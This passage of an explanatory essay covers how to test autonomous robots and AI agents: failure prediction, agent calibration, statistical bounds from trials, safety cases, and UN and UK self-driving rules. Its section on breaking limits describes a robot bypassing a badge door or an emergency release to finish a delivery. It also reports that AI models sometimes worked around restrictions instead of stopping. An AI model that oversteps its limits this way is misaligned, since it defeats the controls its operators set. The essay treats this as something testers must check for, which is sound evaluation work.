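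Rabiee and colleagues' system correctly predicted more than 70% of failures in a simulated town that was new to it, both those that a person could fix and those that ended the task. They also report more than 80% fewer navigation failures than with an earlier method that avoids a place only after failing there. When they drove a real robot more than 1.5 kilometres around one floor of a building, their system again had the fewest failures.

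However, most of its wrong predictions involved causes of failure that looked very different from those in its training data, and hidden changes are likely to produce such cases. A test of stopping therefore has to include causes of failure that the robot hasn't trained on. The robot's record of predicting familiar failures can't replace that test.

### Confidence and consistency in AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues measured related abilities in AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. They tested 15 models on 165 research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time, or changed the format of the data.

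They also asked the agents how confident they were after each task. Calibration measures whether stated confidence matches the success rate, and discrimination measures whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are useless for deciding when to stop. Recent models were clearly better calibrated than older ones. Their discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on the more open-ended tasks in GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse at telling which attempts had failed.

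The researchers measured consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of successful attempts at each task. A task that a model always completes or always fails scores 1, while one it completes in four of five attempts scores 0.36. All the models had low consistency. Overall reliability, which combined consistency, robustness and the quality of the confidence reports, had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases.

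The newest models in the study included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results may not hold for the stronger models of autumn 2026. The researchers also used only one harness for each benchmark. But their argument about supervision doesn't depend on the scores. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who checks its work but unacceptable on its own. Rabanser and colleagues therefore propose that agents with more autonomy should have to be more reliable.

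### How much 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the delivery robot causes no harm in n independent trials. If its true rate of harm is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

With 300 trials without harm, the bound is 1%. A robot that caused harm after 1% or more of such changes would have at most a 5% chance of passing. The test therefore supports the table's claim about harm. If the testers also count eight or fewer undelivered parcels in the 300 trials, the test also supports the claim that fewer than 5% go undelivered.

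A good robot can easily fail this test. If its true rate of harm is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without an incident. The testers could allow one harmful trip, but they would then need 473 trials to support the same 1% bound. They have to choose the number of trials in advance, because a maker who can extend the test until the result looks good will eventually have a lucky stretch.

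A limit of 1% may also be too high. In a building with 100 such changes a year, it would allow about one harmful trip a year. That may be tolerable if the harm is a scratched door, but not if it is an injury. For an injury limit of one in 100,000, the testers would need 300,000 trials without an injury.

### 275 million miles

The problem is much larger for cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If C is the required confidence and R is the chance of getting through one mile without a death, the distance is

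n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R) = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 self-driving cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, even if nobody died. If the cars had a death rate 20% lower than human drivers, they would need to drive 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing it, which would take the same fleet about 500 years.

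It takes less driving to test a car's safety on more common events. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would support the claim that an autonomous car's injury rate is no higher than theirs. Large differences are also easier to demonstrate than small ones, which is why Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to show a reduction in injury crashes.

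Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove safety by test driving before releasing the cars to the public. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 vehicles had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Waymo, which grew out of that project, has since driven 271 million miles. This shows that fleets can reach such distances, but Waymo did so mostly by carrying paying passengers among the public. The strongest statistical evidence therefore comes after other people have already been exposed to the risk.

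### Why the proof can expire

In the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) calls the RAND calculation dated and lists several problems with relying on mileage, including that any software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience.

Suppose the delivery robot makes 20 trips a night and receives an update every week, so each version makes 140 trips. If the manager treats every version as a new system, a week without failures supports only the claim that the failure rate is no more than about 2%, even if the robot has worked for years. Treating every version as new is too strict for a small correction to a map, but other updates can damage older skills. The maker can recover some of the lost evidence by repeating the old trials with the new version and explaining why the rest of the earlier evidence should still apply.

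The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 changes with ten attempts at each. If all ten attempts at a change always end the same way, the test contains only 30 independent results and the bound is about 10%. More generally, if trials come in groups of m and results within a group correlate at ρ, their effective number is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

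With ρ = 0.5, the 300 trials give as much information as about 55 independent trials, and the bound is 5.5%. Testing many different changes is therefore better than repeating a few.

More trials can't compensate for kinds of change that the testers never tried. Suppose the trials cover 90% of the changes that will happen in the building and support a failure rate of 1% on those. If nothing is known about the other 10%, the overall rate could be as high as

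0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%

Even 300,000 clean trials of the familiar kinds would leave it at about 10%. The manager can estimate the size of the gap with a formula that the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised. The chance that the next change is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once, divided by the total number of changes. If the caretakers logged 200 changes last year and 12 kinds appeared only once, that chance is about 6%. The estimate fails if the building starts to change in different ways, for example when a new tenant moves in.

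### Safety cases

Tests alone can't establish that rare harms will stay rare, so engineers often combine test results with other evidence in a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. Engineers break a broad claim into narrower ones and give the reasons for believing each.

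For example, the robot's maker might claim that it will fall down the stairs less than once in 10,000 trips. The tests support only a bound of 1% on how often the robot steers towards them. The maker therefore adds a downward-facing sensor that cuts the power at an edge, and shows that this sensor fails at most once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, the risk per trip is at most

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

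The claim that the camera and the edge sensor fail independently also needs evidence, because water on the floor might confuse both. If a shared cause defeats both on one trip in 10,000, the risk is about 11 in 100,000, and the claim is false. Such failures do happen, as when the five detectors all missed the same stop sign. After release, the maker has to monitor how often the edge sensor cuts the power. If that happens on 3% of trips, the 1% figure was wrong, and the maker has to revise the argument before anyone gets hurt.

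UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL, requires a safety case of this kind. Developers have to address a long list of hazards, submit to an independent assessment, and track measurements that would reveal a false assumption. The standard doesn't set a pass mark or prescribe particular road tests.

Unlike a finite test, a safety case can cover rare events and future versions. But the maker usually writes it and may overlook the same hazards in the argument as in the design. The outsiders who choose the hidden changes can reduce this risk, because each failure they find may expose an assumption the maker didn't know it had made.

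### The United Nations rules

A UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), performance must match or exceed that of a competent human driver. Manufacturers must also:

- run an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system,
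- show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible,
- demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk,
- record safety data and keep reporting on performance after release.

Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explain that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass marks. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* adds that manufacturers must combine simulation, controlled tests and real-world data, because no single method is sufficient. This approach fits the statistics, but the result then depends heavily on how well the authorities examine each case. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that officials were still drafting interpretive guidance for a September meeting.

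The forum added the same rules to two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a manufacturer can sell an approved vehicle in the other member countries without further checks. The United States, Canada and China take part only through the 1998 agreement, which doesn't include mutual recognition. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but a UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* gave January 2027. The rules cover road vehicles. UN expert groups concluded that delivery robots might need their own category in future, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

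### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024. To pass the Act's self-driving test, a vehicle must have a feature intended to let it travel autonomously, and must be able to do so safely and legally using that feature. The Act also requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

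The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes ten principles. One is that vehicles should adapt their driving to the road and the weather. Another is that vehicles should operate only within their designed limits, recognise those limits and have a strategy for when they might exceed them. The latter principle comes close to requiring competence awareness. The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

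The government decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It expected British trials to be too small to show whether vehicles had met one, and collision figures would arrive after the decision to authorise a vehicle. It proposes to assess behaviour instead, assuming that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers. This is a version of step 4, and it could fail if a car behaves well in the situations that examiners choose and badly in others. As a check, the Act requires the government to monitor the vehicles in use and publish a report every year.

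### Reaching the goal by breaking a limit

A robot with no adaptation gap can still be unfit to work alone. If a delivery robot finds its usual door locked, it might follow an employee through a door that requires a badge, or press the emergency release and set off the alarm. It would deliver the parcel quickly, and the test would count this as a successful adaptation. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

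The testers therefore have to list the limits as well as the goal. In some trials, the robot should be unable to deliver the parcel without breaking a limit, so that the correct response is to bring it back. A robot that is better at finding ways round obstacles might also be better at finding ways round limits. In the study by Rabanser and colleagues, the most capable model from each company had the best record of following the rules on τ-bench. But the most common violation there was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which can be a simple mistake, so the result is weak evidence about what a capable model does when it can reach its goal only by breaking a rule.

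Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score as

1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation

Suppose one robot commits minor violations, with a severity of 0.25, on 10% of trips. Another commits the most serious kind, with a severity of 1, on 2.5% of trips. Both robots score 0.975, although the manager might accept only the first. The researchers keep this score out of their overall measure of reliability because an average can hide rare catastrophes. For the same reason, the manager should set a separate limit for each serious kind of harm.

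### What each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition score on a benchmark | accuracy on similar images | accuracy in this building, and all behaviour |
| Recognition test in the building | accuracy under the conditions sampled | whether the robot acts well on what it recognises |
| Open-loop test of planned actions | comparisons between similar systems | recovery from the robot's own mistakes |
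| Closed-loop test in familiar conditions | competence at ordinary deliveries | the response to a change |
| Closed-loop test with hidden changes | a limit on the failure rate for the kinds of change sampled | other changes, later versions and very rare harms |
| Trials where the robot should stop | whether it gives up safely and respects the listed limits | limits and dangers that the testers didn't think of |
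| Safety case | reasons to expect that rare harms will stay rare | mistaken assumptions and shared causes of failure |
| Operating record with help on call | the performance of the robot and its support staff together | what happens when nobody answers |
| Operating record without supervision | the performance of those versions in that place over that period | future updates and changes that haven't happened yet |
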